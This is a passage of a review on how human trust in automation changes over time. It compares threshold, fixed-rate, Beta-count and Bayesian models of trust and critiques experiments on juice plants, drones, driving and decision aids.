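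Each row of the next table changes one or two settings. The controller always recovers as soon as the operator stops using it, and the last column counts from that recovery.

| Setting | Leaves on step | Returns on step |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 3 | 5 |
| No inertia in trust (*s* = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| No threshold (θ = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Less clear display (*b*₁ = 2) | 5 | 7 |
| Unclear display (*b*₁ = 10) | 18 | 30 |
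| Controller hidden during manual control | 3 | 157 |
| Hidden, with no inertia in trust | 1 | 156 |
| Hidden, with no threshold | 1 | 43 |

When the operator can see the controller clearly, she delays switching only if her trust changes slowly (inertia) and must also change a lot before she switches (the threshold). Without inertia, her trust passes the threshold immediately, and even a partial change in trust is enough to make her switch if there is no threshold.

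When she can't see the controller, the inertia of trust has little effect on how long she stays away. Removing it shortens her absence from 157 steps to 156, while removing the threshold shortens it to 43, because her belief no longer has to drift almost all the way back to its starting point before she returns.

The threshold can also keep people from switching at all. Suppose the repaired controller reaches a capability of 0.85 and the operator judges it accurately. Her trust rises to 0.85, above her self-confidence of 0.6 but below the 0.87 needed for her to switch, so she keeps working by hand. If the controller's capability had fallen only to 0.4, she would have kept using it despite trusting herself more. In both cases her trust matches the controller's capability, so helping her judge the controller more accurately would not change what she does.

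### Testing the model on the juice plant

Gao and Lee compared the model with an experiment by Katrina See in which 24 people ran a later version of the juice plant. Participants completed 38 four-minute trials over three days. Each trial began under automatic control, but participants could switch to manual control and back at any time. The second and third days each started with six trials without faults, followed by ten in which either automatic or manual control had a fault that grew from trial to trial. Each participant had faults in automatic control on one of these days and in manual control on the other.

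In an experiment with 24 people, one group heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant, while the other heard unrelated noise. People who heard the meaningful sound had better-calibrated trust, and both their trust and their reliance showed less inertia when the automation had a fault. This is fairly direct evidence that some of the lag comes from the interface, since the plant worked the same way for both groups and only the sound differed. The sample was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

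Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 trials and compared how much time the real and simulated operators spent under automatic control. They set *b*₁ to 2 for the sound and 10 for the noise. The model explained the following shares of the variance in how people used the automation:

| | Automation faults first | Manual faults first |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 74% | 77% |
| Meaningful sound | 77% | 79% |

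The model also matched average trust reasonably well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90. It did worse on self-confidence for people who heard noise and had manual faults first, where the correlation was 0.47. Gao and Lee attribute most of that mismatch to one participant, whose self-confidence fell drastically when the fault began.

These fits are less impressive than they look, because Gao and Lee chose some of the settings by searching for values that matched the same data. A model with several adjustable numbers can fit one experiment well and still predict the next one poorly. Gao and Lee acknowledge that a good fit is not enough and call for tests on a wider range of tasks.

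### Where does inertia in reliance come from?

A more informative result comes from changing one setting at a time. Gao and Lee did this for the people who heard the meaningful sound and had manual faults first:

| Setting | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Chosen settings | 79% |
| No inertia in trust (*s* = 1) | 77% |
| Trust never responds to belief (*s* = 0) | 38% |
| Perfectly clear display (*b*₁ = 1) | 80% |
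| Almost opaque display (*b*₁ = 100) | 35% |
| No threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
| Very high threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |

Removing the inertia of trust lowers the model's performance by only two percentage points, while removing the threshold ruins it. It is partly right to conclude that people were slow to change how they ran the plant because they needed a strong reason to switch, and hardly at all because their trust changed slowly. But the comparison is weaker evidence for this than it first appears.

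The threshold matters so much because people usually spent all four minutes of a trial under automatic control or all four under manual control. Trust and self-confidence fluctuate in the model, so without a threshold the simulated operators constantly switch between the two. The 6% therefore shows that people tend to stay with one kind of control from minute to minute, but not how much the threshold delayed their return after a fault had ended.

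Operators may also stay with their current choice because switching takes effort, or because they decide at the start of each trial how to run it and don't reconsider. Either would produce the same all-or-nothing pattern as a threshold. The model's thresholds stand for whatever makes people keep their current choice when trust and self-confidence are close.

The run without inertia in trust also kept some of the slow learning, because with *b*₁ at 2, belief still closed only half the gap on each step. If we apply those settings to the worked example, trust falls from 0.9 to 0.55, 0.38 and 0.29, as in the first table, but the delay is now in the belief equation instead of the trust equation. The run with a perfectly clear display removes the delay in belief but keeps the one in trust. Gao and Lee changed one setting at a time, so these comparisons don't show how the model would perform with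 neither delay.

The experiment was also a weak test of how quickly trust changes. The faults grew gradually, so someone whose trust lagged slightly would have behaved much like someone who responded at once. An abrupt fault would show the difference more clearly. The model runs several steps within each trial, so a lag of a few steps could be over before the trial ended. Yet the value of 0.5 for *s* came from Lee and Moray's study, where each step was a whole trial.

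Reliance can therefore be slow to change even when trust changes quickly, which is another reason not to infer trust from use alone.

### What the experiment could not show about hidden automation

In the worked example, the longest delay by far came from hiding the controller. See's experiment could not test this because each trial began under automatic control, so everyone saw how well the automation was working before deciding whether to use it. Gao and Lee therefore treated its performance as always visible.

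Manual control was different, because participants learned how well they could run the plant by hand only when they did so. This made the model sensitive to people's initial belief in their own skill. When Gao and Lee started the simulated operators with a belief of 0.2 in their manual skill and 1 in the automation, the fit dropped to 29%. With the two values reversed, it was still 75%, because the simulated operators saw the automation working at the start of every trial and their belief in it soon rose. If they started with little belief in their manual skill, they could leave the automation on and never find out that the belief was wrong.

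To explore what happens when operators cannot see how automation is performing, Gao and Lee ran a separate simulation in which a controller failed and later recovered. Operators who could see its performance behaved the same as those who could not until it recovered, but were then more likely to return to using it. Gao and Lee suggest that this could explain why earlier experiments conflict. Trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's plant, but in two other studies people resumed using automation as soon as it recovered.

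The explanation is plausible, but a simulation can't confirm it. The result follows from the simulation's rule that people learn nothing about a hidden controller, and the length of the delay depends on *b*₀, which the plant data hardly constrain. Setting *b*₀ to 50 improved the fit by 5% in one of the four conditions and made no difference in the other three. To test the explanation directly, researchers could give two groups the same controller with the same faults, and let only one group see what the controller would have done while it was off.

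### Thresholds in later work

The idea that people compare trust with self-confidence has some support outside the plant. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* describes a small body of research on automation that people can turn on and off, in which a combination of trust and self-confidence influenced decisions to use the automation, but its accuracy and the difficulty of the task did not. This fits the model, in which accuracy affects use only through what people believe about it. The findings provide little evidence on whether people wait for the difference between trust and self-confidence to reach a certain size.

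*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) combines slow changes in trust with thresholds that differ from person to person. In the experiment, 16 people drove through a simulated city in a car that could steer and control its own speed, and passed through several construction zones. At intersections, they reported their trust, workload and perceived risk. The model updates all three every second and predicts that a driver will use the automation if her trust is above her personal threshold, or if her perceived risk or workload crosses its own threshold.

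In the typical driver, trust changed the slowest of the three and perceived risk changed the fastest. The share of trust that carried over from one second to the next was close to 1. At a carry-over of 0.99 per second, for example, a gap would take 69 seconds to halve. But the automation made no mistakes during the drive, so drivers had little reason to revise their opinion of it. Their trust may have changed slowly as much because the car performed steadily as because of inertia.

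Two people whose trust changes at the same pace can still take different amounts of time to change their behavior if their thresholds for relying on the system differ. Jeevanandam and Jain imagine one driver with trust of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, and another with trust of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4. If both began to lose trust equally fast, the second would take over from the car after losing 0.1, and the first after losing 0.6.

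Each of these thresholds is the same for stopping and resuming use of the automation. A driver whose reliance depends on trust alone stops using it when her trust falls below 0.4 and starts again when her trust rises above 0.4. Unlike Gao and Lee's model, this one has no range in which she simply continues what she was doing, so any delay must come from how slowly her trust changes and how far it is from the threshold.

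The driving data don't show which version is better. Jeevanandam and Jain's model correctly reproduced whether the automation was on or off more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers. However, it was always right for two of those drivers because they never switched and it predicted that they wouldn't. In a harder test, the model used the first half of the drive to predict the second half for seven drivers it had fitted well. It was right more than 80% of the time for four of them, but only about 40% of the time for two others.

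The model also assumes that trust develops the same way whether the automation is on or off. That lets researchers estimate a driver's settings from about eight minutes of driving, but it leaves out the observation loop. Jeevanandam and Jain plan to relax this assumption in later work, which would let the model represent a driver who learns less about the car while steering it herself.

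## When is it reasonable to change trust slowly?

A single bad result may be one of the occasional failures that even a reliable system has, or it may be the first sign that the system has got worse. The user can't tell which, so a lag in trust isn't necessarily a mistake.

Suppose the bookkeeper's program has sorted 950 of 1,000 claims correctly. If its accuracy never changes, one more error lowers the record from 95% to 94.9%, and her trust should hardly change. But if the program could have developed a fault that morning, the old claims are a poor guide to how it works now, and she should give the error much more weight.

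### Counting every event or favouring recent ones

Gao and Lee's equation updates trust at a fixed rate, so each new result moves trust the same fraction of the way toward that result, whether the person has used the system for a day or for ten years. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) estimates people's trust in an AI assistant from the correctness of its answers. It tries a rule of this kind and another that uses only the last five answers. Old results soon have little or no effect under either rule.

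Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang built a model that never forgets. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, a person's trust depends on two running totals, *a* for good experiences and *b* for bad ones:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

This is the mean of a Beta distribution, a curve showing how probable each value between 0 and 1 is. The curve gets narrower as *a* and *b* grow. Each success adds a weight *w*ₛ to *a*, and each failure adds a weight *w*f to *b*. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent what the person thinks before using the system. (The review by Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues prints the two cases for *b* the wrong way round, so that successes would count as bad experiences. The original paper has them right.)

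Suppose trust equals *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* both start at 1. Each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 2 to *b*, since experiments suggest that failures weigh more. After ten successes, trust is 11/12, or 0.92. A failure then lowers it to 11/14, or 0.79. After 100 successes, the same failure would lower trust only from 0.99 to 0.97.

In this model, a failure lowers trust by a fraction *w*f / (*a* + *b* + *w*f) of its current value. The drop is 14% after 10 successes and 2% after 100. The model therefore works like a fixed-rate rule, except that its rate shrinks with experience, so inertia grows. The table compares the model with a fixed-rate rule that has a rate of 0.2, starting from trust of 0.5 and treating a success as 1 and a failure as 0.

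| What has happened | Trust, counting every event | Trust, fixed rate of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 successes | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 10 successes, then a failure | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 100 successes | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 100 successes, then a failure | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 100 successes, then 10 failures alternating with 10 successes | 0.84 | 0.56 |

If a system's reliability is constant, trust becomes accurate by changing slowly, so counting all past outcomes equally is better than updating trust at a fixed rate. For a system that is right 95% of the time, trust updated at the fixed rate of 0.2 keeps varying around the true figure with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, however long the person uses the system. An equally weighted count would have a typical error of about 2 points after 100 tasks and 0.7 after 1,000.

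Trust becomes less accurate when successes and failures have unequal weights. Guo and Yang show that if the system's reliability is *r*, trust eventually settles at *r w*ₛ / (*r w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*f). With our weights, trust settles at 0.90 for a system that is right 95% of the time and at 0.33 for one that is right half the time. If we read trust as the share of correct results a person expects, both figures are too low, and more experience won't raise them.

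A failure can also change trust more than a success does, even when both have the same weight. If trust is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, it can fall by 0.9 but rise by only 0.1, so a failure moves it nine times as far as a success.

### When the system changes

The last row of the table shows where counting goes wrong. After 100 successes, the system's reliability falls to 50%, but 20 tasks later trust is still 0.84. It would take 200 tasks at the new reliability to bring trust down to 0.5, compared with 20 tasks if the system had begun with only 10 successes. The longer a system has worked well, the longer a person who counts every event takes to accept that it no longer does.

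Counting also ignores the order of events. Suppose one program failed 10 times when it was new and has since worked 100 times in a row, while another worked 100 times and has just failed 10 times in a row. The model gives both a trust of 0.83, but few people would hesitate to choose the first.

Guo and Yang's model assumes that a robot's capability stays constant, which is false if the robot learns and improves. They list this assumption among the model's limitations and call for research on such robots. A rule that updates trust at a fixed rate doesn't need this assumption, because old results count for less over time, but it changes trust too much after chance failures when capability hasn't changed.

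Dekarske and colleagues suggest that a "recency bias" may affect how people judge software agents. "Bias" seems harsh here, since some participants in their experiment worked with agents whose capability varied from trial to trial, and recent results deserve extra weight when capability varies.

### When should a person learn faster?

Ideally, people would learn slowly from a stable system and quickly from one that has probably changed. Bayes' theorem shows how to combine a new result with an earlier estimate of the chance that something has gone wrong.

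The bookkeeper's program gets 95 out of 100 claims right when it works and 60 when it is faulty. It makes errors eight times as often when faulty (40% against 5%), so each error multiplies the odds of a fault by eight. If she puts the chance that a fault has appeared at one in 1,000, a single error raises it to 0.8%, and she should still expect about 95 of the next hundred claims to be correct. But if the provider changed the program last night and she puts the chance of a fault at one in five, the same error raises it to 67%, and she should lower the number she expects to be correct from 88 to 72.

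If the chance of a fault starts at one in 1,000, two errors in a row raise it to 6%, three to 34% and four to 80%. If she reported her trust after every claim, her reports would barely change at first and then drop steeply, so trust that hardly moves is not always a sign of stubbornness.

Correct claims are weaker evidence than errors, because even the faulty program gets most claims right. Each correct claim multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.63, so it takes four or five to cancel out one error. Giving failures more weight can therefore be reasonable when a system is usually right.

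The same arithmetic applies after the repair. If the bookkeeper is 99% sure that the program is still faulty, ten correct claims in a row should lower that to 50%, and twenty should lower it to 1%. In the first section's example, she took six weeks to return to the program. If she checks even a few dozen claims a week, that is much longer than she needs to judge how well it works now.

Her slow return to trust may be quite reasonable as a judgment of how long the program will keep working. She has seen one breakdown in not much more than a year, and twenty correct claims are no evidence about when the next breakdown will come. Her estimate of the program's present accuracy should recover within days, but her estimate of its stability should take many months. She could act on both estimates by going back to the program soon and checking it more often than she used to.

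Experiments outside automation suggest that people can adjust how fast they learn, though not always by the right amount. *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) had people choose repeatedly between two options and learn from the rewards. They learned faster when the chances of reward kept switching than when they stayed the same. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) asked people to judge whether the source of a series of signals had changed. People underreacted most when changes were common and the signals were clear, and overreacted most when changes were rare and the signals were noisy. If this carries over to automation, trust should lag furthest behind systems that change often and whose good and bad periods are easy to tell apart.

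All of this depends on the person knowing roughly how likely the system is to change. *Not someone, but something* (2025), an opinion paper on medical AI, argues that clinicians need to know when a system is stable and when it has changed. It also claims that trust erodes if a system changes silently. That can happen, but a silent decline can just as well leave trust too high, as in the last row of the table.

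### Accumulated trust and a fixed expectation

A person's past can affect trust through more than one channel. Akash, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic modeling of trust in human-machine interactions*, modelled people's trust in a sensor that detects obstacles. In the notation of Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, slightly shortened, trust changes from one step to the next as follows:

*T*(*n* + 1) − *T*(*n*) = αₑ[*E*(*n*) − *T*(*n*)] + α꜀[*C*(*n*) − *T*(*n*)] + α_b[*B* − *T*(*n*)]

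*E* is the latest experience with the system. *C* is accumulated trust, an average of the person's past levels of trust in which older levels gradually lose weight. *B* is an expectation the person brings along, which stays constant throughout the interaction. The three α coefficients set how strongly each one pulls on present trust. Accumulated trust follows its own rule, in which γ sets how fast older levels fade:

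*C*(*n* + 1) = (1 − γ)*C*(*n*) + γ*T*(*n*)

For example, suppose *E* is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, αₑ is 0.2, α꜀ is 0.25, α_b is 0.05, γ is 0.05 and *B* is 0.5. After a long run of successes, trust and accumulated trust both settle at 0.9. A failure then lowers trust to 0.70. If the next result is a success, trust rises to 0.80, but it would reach only 0.75 without the effect of accumulated trust. If the next result is another failure, trust falls to 0.60 instead of 0.55.

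Accumulated trust therefore speeds recovery from an isolated failure but slows the response to a lasting fault, so whether it helps depends on whether the system has changed. In this model, the length of the record makes no difference once trust has settled, and a person reacts to a failure the same way after 10,000 successes as after 1,000. In Guo and Yang's model, she would react about a tenth as much after 10,000 successes as after 1,000.

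The fixed expectation has a more lasting effect. When results stay the same for long enough, accumulated trust catches up with present trust and stops pulling on it. What remains is a weighted average of experience and expectation:

*T* = (αₑ*E* + α_b*B*) / (αₑ + α_b)

In the example, trust never rises above 0.9, even for a perfect system. In Guo and Yang's model, a strong initial opinion also slows changes in trust, but its influence fades as results build up. In a single session, it would be hard to distinguish a permanent expectation from an opinion that fades very slowly.

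### How well do the models predict individuals?

Akash and colleagues fitted their model to data from 581 people and reported a goodness of fit of about 80% for the general population, but this doesn't show how well the model fits each person.

*Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust during Human-Machine Interactions* (2019) adds a second experiment, with 333 participants, on missed obstacles and false alarms. Participants from the United States trusted the system less than participants from India and reacted more strongly to misses. These are still differences between groups, and we could not predict from a person's nationality how her trust will change after the next miss.

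Guo and Yang predicted individual people's trust. Their data came from 39 people who steered simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' pictures, with help from automatic detection that was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time. For each person, Guo and Yang estimated the model's typical settings from the other 38 people. The model then used the person's own trust ratings from the first 10 trials, and from every tenth trial after that, to predict their other ratings across the 100 trials.

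Guo and Yang's model had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for OPTIMo, a model that infers trust from a robot's performance and a supervisor's behaviour. Guo and Yang had to adapt both of the other models to work from the drones' successes and failures, so OPTIMo ran without the behavioural evidence it was built to use. Their own model became less accurate with fewer ratings to correct it, and its error rose to 0.085 with one rating every 25 trials.

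They attribute their model's success to the shrinking effect of each new result, because most participants' trust varied at first and then settled. But each person's drones kept the same reliability throughout, so the experiment met the assumption of constant capability. This gave a model that counts every event an advantage it would lose if the detection broke down halfway through.

*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) applied the same model to a harder case. Forty-five people searched 100 simulated houses while a drone advised them whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. The vehicle protected the soldier but took time, so it wasn't obvious what counted as good advice. The researchers counted advice as a success if following it gave a better immediate result than ignoring it. The model's error was 0.127.

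### Types of people

The errors vary greatly from person to person. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into Bayesian decision makers, whose trust follows the model; oscillators, whose trust swings widely; and disbelievers, whose trust stays very low. Bhat and colleagues found the same three types.

So did *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024), with 130 people and a threat detector that was right only 62 to 70% of the time. The last two columns of the table come from putting each type's average settings, along with 66 successes and 34 failures, into the model.

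| Type | People | Model's error | Trust at the start | Trust after 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 0.057 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.064 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.243 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

All three curves are almost flat. Average settings may not describe any one person, and a detector whose reliability never changes gives people little reason to change their minds. Still, judging by the table, "Bayesian decision maker" seems too generous a name. The researchers sorted people by their average trust and by how closely the model matched their ratings, so a person could qualify by giving fairly high and steady ratings. The model fits the disbelievers nearly as well, although their average settings give one failure the weight of 15 successes. For the oscillators, the model's curve is nearly flat, while their actual ratings swing up and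 down.

Low trust hurt performance on the tracking task that participants had to do while looking for threats. Disbelievers checked the pictures themselves on 78% of trials, compared with 51% for Bayesian decision makers. They scored 562 points out of 1,000 on the tracking task, against 695, and were not significantly better at detecting threats.

Chung and Yang also tried to predict a person's type from a questionnaire. Seven of the 28 traits they measured differed between the types. Disbelievers, for example, expected less of automation, as they did in Bhat and colleagues' experiment. A decision tree based on the seven traits was right 70% of the time. But 91 of the 130 participants were Bayesian decision makers, so always guessing that type would be right just as often. The tree is useful only if it can pick out the other two types. Chung and Yang report that it did this fairly well, but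 they tested it on only a fifth of the participants.

In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) showed 138 people a recorded drive in an automated car through ten intersections. The car braked late and hard at some of them. Two groups were enough to classify the participants, with 102 "confident" and 36 "skeptical". The skeptical group started with less trust, lost it faster after hard braking and had less afterwards.

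Using a separate model for each group cut the average squared error in predicting trust by about 30%, while grouping people by age, gender or driving style cut it by 11% at most. However, the researchers formed the first set of groups from ratings given over the whole drive. A car wouldn't have those ratings for a new driver, so it couldn't achieve the full improvement at first.

Similar differences appear with AI. *Learning to Trust* (2026) studies how people learn what an AI's stated confidence implies about its accuracy, and separates those who learn this from those who don't.

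### Are people slower than they should be?

The right standard for judging whether people change their trust too slowly depends on whether the system changes. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, the AI's accuracy on each task was fixed, so counting every result was the correct way to estimate it.

The experiment also allowed for people who had good reason to start with a firm opinion. Before each task, participants said what they would believe after seeing one correct answer or one wrong one. Someone who would hardly change her mind has a strong starting belief, as if she had already seen many answers. As Biswas and colleagues write the standard, a person who starts with a belief *p* worth *S* answers should, after *c* correct answers and *f* wrong ones, arrive at:

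(*S p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

If a person's starting belief is 0.7 and carries as much weight as 10 answers, one wrong answer should lower it to 0.64. If it carries as much weight as 100 answers, it should fall only to 0.69. The standard already allows for people who said they would change their minds slowly, so firm starting opinions don't explain why updates were only about half the expected size.

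The researchers couldn't base the standard on participants' own answers in 216 of the 720 blocks of trials, so they set *S* to 10 for those blocks. Still, caution about a changing AI can't explain the slow updating, because participants who suspected the AI was changing should have adjusted their trust more than the standard called for.

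## How do failures, first impressions and the order of events shape trust?

People's trust ratings suggest that an automated aid can make the same mistake twice and lose a different amount of trust each time. Suppose the bookkeeper's program twice suggests the wrong account for a claim. The first time, she ignores the suggestion and files the claim correctly. The second time, she changes her own correct choice to match the program's and later has to explain the error to an auditor. A model that only counts failures would predict the same loss of trust both times.

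### How much trust does a failure cost?

The image-recognition experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* can tell these cases apart. Participants chose an image before and after seeing the aid's advice, then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust from 0 to 100. The first choice, the advice and the final answer could each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Two of them almost never happened, because they required a participant to abandon an answer that the aid had just confirmed. The other six changed trust as follows:

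| First choice | Advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | wrong | −5.0 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | −4.2 |
| right | wrong | right | −3.7 |
| right | right | right | +1.2 |
| wrong | right | wrong | +1.6 |
| wrong | right | right | +1.9 |

Failures changed trust about three times as much as successes did. When both of the participant's answers were wrong, wrong advice lowered trust by 4.2 points and right advice raised it by 1.6. When both answers were right, the figures were 3.7 and 1.2. The effect sizes were 0.66 and 0.62 in Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations (0.2 is considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large).

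Trust also depended on the consequences of the advice. Among participants who first chose correctly, wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if they switched to a wrong answer and by 3.7 if they kept the right one (*d* = 0.36). Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a participant's mistake and by 1.2 when it confirmed their first answer (*d* = 0.53). When the final answer was wrong, wrong advice seemed to lower trust more if the participant had first chosen correctly, but this difference was small (*d* = 0.24) and could be due to chance (*p* = .07). The earlier study *How users adjust trust in automation* found much the same pattern.

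*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* attributes these differences to two biases: outcome bias, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out, and a contrast effect, in which they judge the aid against their own performance. Someone who only wants to know how often the aid is right should ignore both. But trust, as Lee and See define it, concerns whether the aid helps people achieve their goals. By that standard the ratings look fairly sensible, because trust fell furthest when the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one and rose furthest when it turned a wrong answer into a right one.

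The larger effect of failures is also weaker evidence of a bias than it seems, because high trust has more room to fall than to rise. Participants whose aid was right 80% of the time had an average trust of 74 after the last trial. At that level, a failure would move trust 2.8 times as far as a success in someone who gave them equal weight. The ratio in the experiment was close to this, so people may not weigh failures much more heavily than successes.

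### Does a failure cost less once people know the system?

In *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017), 21 people inspected drinking glasses with the help of four automatic quality monitors, using each for 30 trials. Everyone started with a monitor that was always right, then used monitors that were right 90, 80 and 70% of the time, in random order. A light warned of a faulty glass, the participant decided whether to pass or examine the glass, and the screen then showed its true condition. Participants rated their trust after every trial, and the researchers rescaled each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1.

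A single failure lowered trust by an average of 0.17. Two in a row lowered it by 0.32 and three by 0.58, so the third failure seems to have lowered trust more than either of the first two. Later successes, by contrast, had less effect than earlier ones, and five in a row raised trust no more than four did.

Someone who updates trust at a fixed rate would lose less trust with each failure, because less is left to lose. The growing losses look more like those of someone who becomes surer of a fault with each failure. However, most streaks of three failures probably came from the 70% monitor, so the three averages come from somewhat different situations.

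A failure also reduced trust less the longer participants had used a monitor, an effect Yu and colleagues call the inertia of trust. The effect of a success grew over the first nine trials, peaked between about the tenth and eighteenth, and then shrank. Yu and colleagues suggest that people start with high expectations, so an early success seems normal and an early failure is a shock. By the end, average trust in the four monitors closely matched their accuracy.

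Later failures lowered trust less than earlier ones did. This fits the Beta model, in which every result counts for less as experience builds up. But the 70% monitor produced about half of all the failures, and participants' trust in it was falling. Because they had less trust left to lose, later failures would have lowered it less even in a person who never became harder to influence. The 90% monitor would give a cleaner test, but it failed only about three times per person.

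### Gain, sharp loss and slow recovery

Liu and colleagues used simulated drives to sort people into "confident" and "skeptical" groups. In one version, 27 people watched the car brake late and hard at the sixth and tenth of ten intersections. Average trust started at about 77 out of 100, rose over the first five intersections and fell sharply at the sixth. It partly recovered over the next three and fell again at the tenth, but by much less. Trust also rose more slowly after the first failure than it had at the start. Liu and colleagues saw similar trends in other versions, and suggest that recovery is slower because participants now know that the car makes mistakes.

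We can check how much of this needs a special explanation by giving the same ten events to two simple learners. Both start with trust of 75. The first counts every event equally and starts with a record of three successes and one failure. The second moves its trust a fifth of the way towards the latest result after each event.

| | Counts every event | Fixed rate of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 75 | 75 |
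| After five good intersections | 89 | 92 |
| After the first failure | 80 | 73 |
| After three more good intersections | 85 | 86 |
| After the second failure | 79 | 69 |

Both learners gain trust, lose it sharply and partly recover, so people could show this pattern without having a separate way of reacting to errors. The speed of the recovery is more informative. The fixed-rate learner regains trust faster than she first gained it, at 4.3 points per intersection compared with 3.4, because her trust has further to rise. The counting learner regains it more slowly, at 1.5 points compared with 2.8, and the second failure lowers her trust by a third less than the first.

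The drivers therefore behaved more like the counting learner. Their trust may have recovered slowly because each new result changed it less as experience built up, or because the failure made them wary of later successes. Since experience builds up both before and after any failure, we can't tell from the averages which explanation is right.

### When is order more than lag?

People who see the same results in different orders often end up with different levels of trust. This may be a real order effect, in which early events change how people respond to later ones. The difference may also be lag, since anyone who learns gradually is influenced most by recent results.

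A study design in Fox (1996), *The Effects of Information Accuracy on User Trust and Compliance*, helps separate the two. Fox planned to have people drive a simulator through forks in the road while a traffic system told them which branch was free of congestion. Each person would make four drives with ten forks each. For one group, the system's accuracy would rise with each drive, from 40% to 60, 80 and 100%. A second group would get the reverse order, and a third would get 60, 40, 100 and 80%. Everyone would receive 28 correct recommendations over the 40 forks.

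The table shows how average trust would change if every driver updated their trust at a fixed rate of 0.2 and order had no special effect. All drivers start at 80, in line with a hypothesis Fox cites from the trust researcher Muir that people trust a new system highly before they have any experience of it.

| Accuracy of the drive | Trust afterwards, rising order | Trust afterwards, falling order | Trust afterwards, mixed order |
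|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44 | 42 | 42 |
| 60% | 58 | 62 | 62 |
| 80% | 78 | 82 | 81 |
| 100% | 98 | 98 | 94 |

If we asked these drivers for their trust only at the end, the rising group would give 98 and the falling group 42. This gap comes entirely from the accuracy of the last drive, but it could be mistaken for a large effect of order. Comparing the groups after drives of equal accuracy removes most of the difference. After the 80% drive, they are only four points apart. A gap of 20 points there would suggest that the early drives had changed how people responded to the later ones.

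This test depends on how fast people learn. If the learning rate were 0.05 instead of 0.2, trust after the 80% drive would be 69 in the rising group and 85 in the falling group. Researchers therefore need to estimate each person's learning rate or keep the accuracy constant long enough for the lag to fade.

### Automation that gets better or worse

Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, had people use automation whose reliability rose from 80% to 95% in five-point steps for some and fell from 95% to 80% for others. How closely people's trust matched the automation's reliability had little to do with how well they performed. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, point out that Merritt's team didn't report trust separately for the two groups, so it's unclear from the study whether the order affected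 trust.

Its changes in reliability were also small. In 100 trials, an 80% reliable system makes 20 errors on average and an 85% reliable one makes 15, but chance alone typically moves either count by about four. Someone could count every error and still miss such a change, and her trust would then seem to lag.

Rittenberg and colleagues used larger steps. In their first experiment, 98 people made 300 quick decisions about whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares. The mix was always 51 to 49, and the image disappeared after 1.2 seconds. An aid gave its recommendation beforehand. For 53 participants, its reliability rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks of 50 trials, and for the other 45 it fell from 100% to 50%. Everyone knew the aid's accuracy might vary from block to block. They rated their trust and self-confidence every ten trials.

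Trust in the falling aid was high at first and declined after a delay, as expected if trust lags behind reliability. But trust in the rising aid also declined, even as the aid became perfect. Someone who learned gradually from visible successes and failures would instead have grown to trust the rising aid highly, like the rising group in the table above. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to recover once people have used an unreliable system.

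That may be true, but there is another possible explanation. Participants never learned whether they or the aid had been right, so they could judge the aid only by how often it agreed with their own judgment. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time and her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. She will agree with a 50% reliable aid on half the trials and with a perfect aid on 70%, so a 50-point improvement in the aid's reliability will look to her like a 20-point improvement.

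If she started out expecting the aid to agree with her 75% of the time, it would fall short of that in all six blocks. If she also counted every trial and gave her first expectation as much weight as 300 trials, her expectation would drop to 71% after the first block and 67% after the fourth, and then stay there. Her trust would decline for most of the experiment even though the bad start carried no extra weight.

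This could also explain the role of self-confidence. Trust followed the aid's reliability more closely in people who were more confident in their own judgment. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest this may be because confident people felt better able to assess the aid. If they really were more accurate, they also had better evidence of the aid's reliability. For someone who judges correctly 90% of the time, agreement with the aid would rise from 50% to 90%, so she would see most of the improvement.

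In the rising group, task accuracy improved while trust fell, so participants probably followed the aid on at least some trials. However, the experiment didn't record their choices before they saw its advice.

In a second experiment, 49 new people used an aid that was 70% reliable at first, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Their trust rose for four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues recommend that automation be about 70% reliable before people start using it.

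One weakness of this comparison is that the two groups may have differed before they saw any advice, because the researchers recruited them separately and did not assign people to them at random. In the first block, the new group trusted its 70% reliable aid less than the earlier group had trusted a 50% reliable one, which left the new group more room to gain trust and less to lose.

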